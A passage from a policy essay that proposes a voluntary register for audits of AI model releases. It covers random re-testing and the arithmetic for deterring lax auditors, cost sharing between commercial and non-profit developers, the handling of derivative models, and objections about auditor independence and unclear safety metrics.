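8. **Publishing.** The register lists the hashes, the claims, the auditor's name, the methods, the scores and any later corrections.

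The random draw, the common pool and the repeat checks come from the Gujarat experiment. The share of audits to re-test depends on how much an auditor could gain by skipping work. Suppose skipping most of the work on a $45,000 audit saves the auditor $30,000, but getting caught loses them $200,000 in future fees. Cheating is then unprofitable if the chance of getting caught exceeds 15%. If a re-test exposes a bad audit 80% of the time, the scheme has to re-test about 19% of audits.

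The finding on behaviour expires after a year because people keep inventing new ways to get round refusals, but the finding on data needs no expiry date because what the training text contained won't change. The data finding is weak if nobody has confirmed that the company trained on the files it hashed. The auditor can look for traces of the data in saved copies of the model, but re-running even 3% of the training would cost far more than the rest of the audit. Unless somebody pays for that, the register should list the company's use of those files as unconfirmed.

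Derivative models don't inherit the finding on behaviour. If somebody compresses Alder-70B or trains it further, the new file has a different hash and no entry in the register, even if its model card is an exact copy. Whoever publishes it can register it and have it tested. They may still cite the finding about the original training data, provided they also say what data they added. Someone could still copy the claim without following these rules, but a reader could expose them by looking up the hash.

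### Who pays, and what a small developer can afford

These are illustrative costs for each release:

| Item | Cost to the pool |
|---|---|
| Behaviour tests | $20,000 |
| Search of the training data | $25,000 |
| Re-tests, averaged over all releases | $9,000 |
| Register and administration | $6,000 |
| Total | $60,000 |

This is well below the estimate for AAL-1, because the auditor checks two narrow claims rather than the company's overall safety. The scheme would need $2.4 million a year to handle 30 commercial and 10 non-profit releases. The commercial developers could cover all of it by paying $80,000 each, whatever the audit finds. Governments and large business users might also contribute, since they benefit from the findings.

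A voluntary scheme can't make companies pay, so it needs customers who insist that models be registered. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement. A government that bought only registered models would give companies a reason to join without a new law.

For a non-profit that trains a 70-billion-parameter model, a $60,000 audit costs less than 1% as much as the computing. The non-profit may still struggle to find the money, because a public supercomputing centre often donates the computing, whereas the non-profit has to pay for the audit itself. A volunteer group that spends $5,000 adapting somebody else's model could not afford an audit that costs twelve times as much.

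A small developer with no outside funding could still sign its files, word its claims precisely, and publish its test code and the model's raw answers. This might take a few days if the team keeps good records during training. If the developer can also publish its training data, rightholders and researchers can search it for free. These steps don't amount to an audit, but they give readers more evidence than a bare claim of compliance.

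### Objections to such a scheme

A scheme that charged every developer the full price of an audit would mostly include large companies, and readers might take a developer's absence as a bad sign when it only meant that the developer couldn't afford the fee. Commercial developers might fairly object to paying for other developers' audits, especially if non-profits compete with them for users. A modest fee for non-profits with some income would be a reasonable compromise.

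A common pool also doesn't guarantee independent auditors. Few people have the skills, and Brundage and colleagues note that many of them own shares in leading AI companies. Choosing auditors at random achieves very little if there are only two firms to choose from. The companies that fund the pool might also try to influence whoever runs it. Brundage and colleagues want a separate body to oversee auditors, modeled on the American regulator that inspects accounting firms. Publishing each auditor's record in the re-tests would also help by exposing lenient auditors. The risk won't disappear in a field this small, so the scheme would probably have to admit specialists with past ties to the companies and disclose those ties.

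A more basic problem is that testers don't agree on how to measure safety. Two competent auditors could write different secret questions and reach different verdicts on Alder-70B. The scheme can reduce this problem by accepting only narrow claims and publishing the types of question. It should reject claims that no current test can support, such as the absence of hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu compared seven sets of AI rules and principles from around the world. They rated only Singapore's AI Verify, which breaks broad principles down into specific tests, as even partly verifiable with the access outsiders now have.

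Even then, some people will read an entry in the register as certification that the model is safe. The scheme could issue no badge and let developers quote only the full claim, with its date and score. That would make the scheme less attractive to marketing departments, so some companies would stay away.

Open projects might suffer most from the extra scrutiny because their faults are easier to find. This scheme removes some of that disadvantage, since a company that hides its data can't get a finding about it. Projects should also be able to correct an honest mistake and keep their entry, with the correction on record. Paperwork is a harder problem, because waiving the fee doesn't give volunteers more time. If public buyers began to require registration, some small projects with clean data would lose users to companies that can afford a compliance department.
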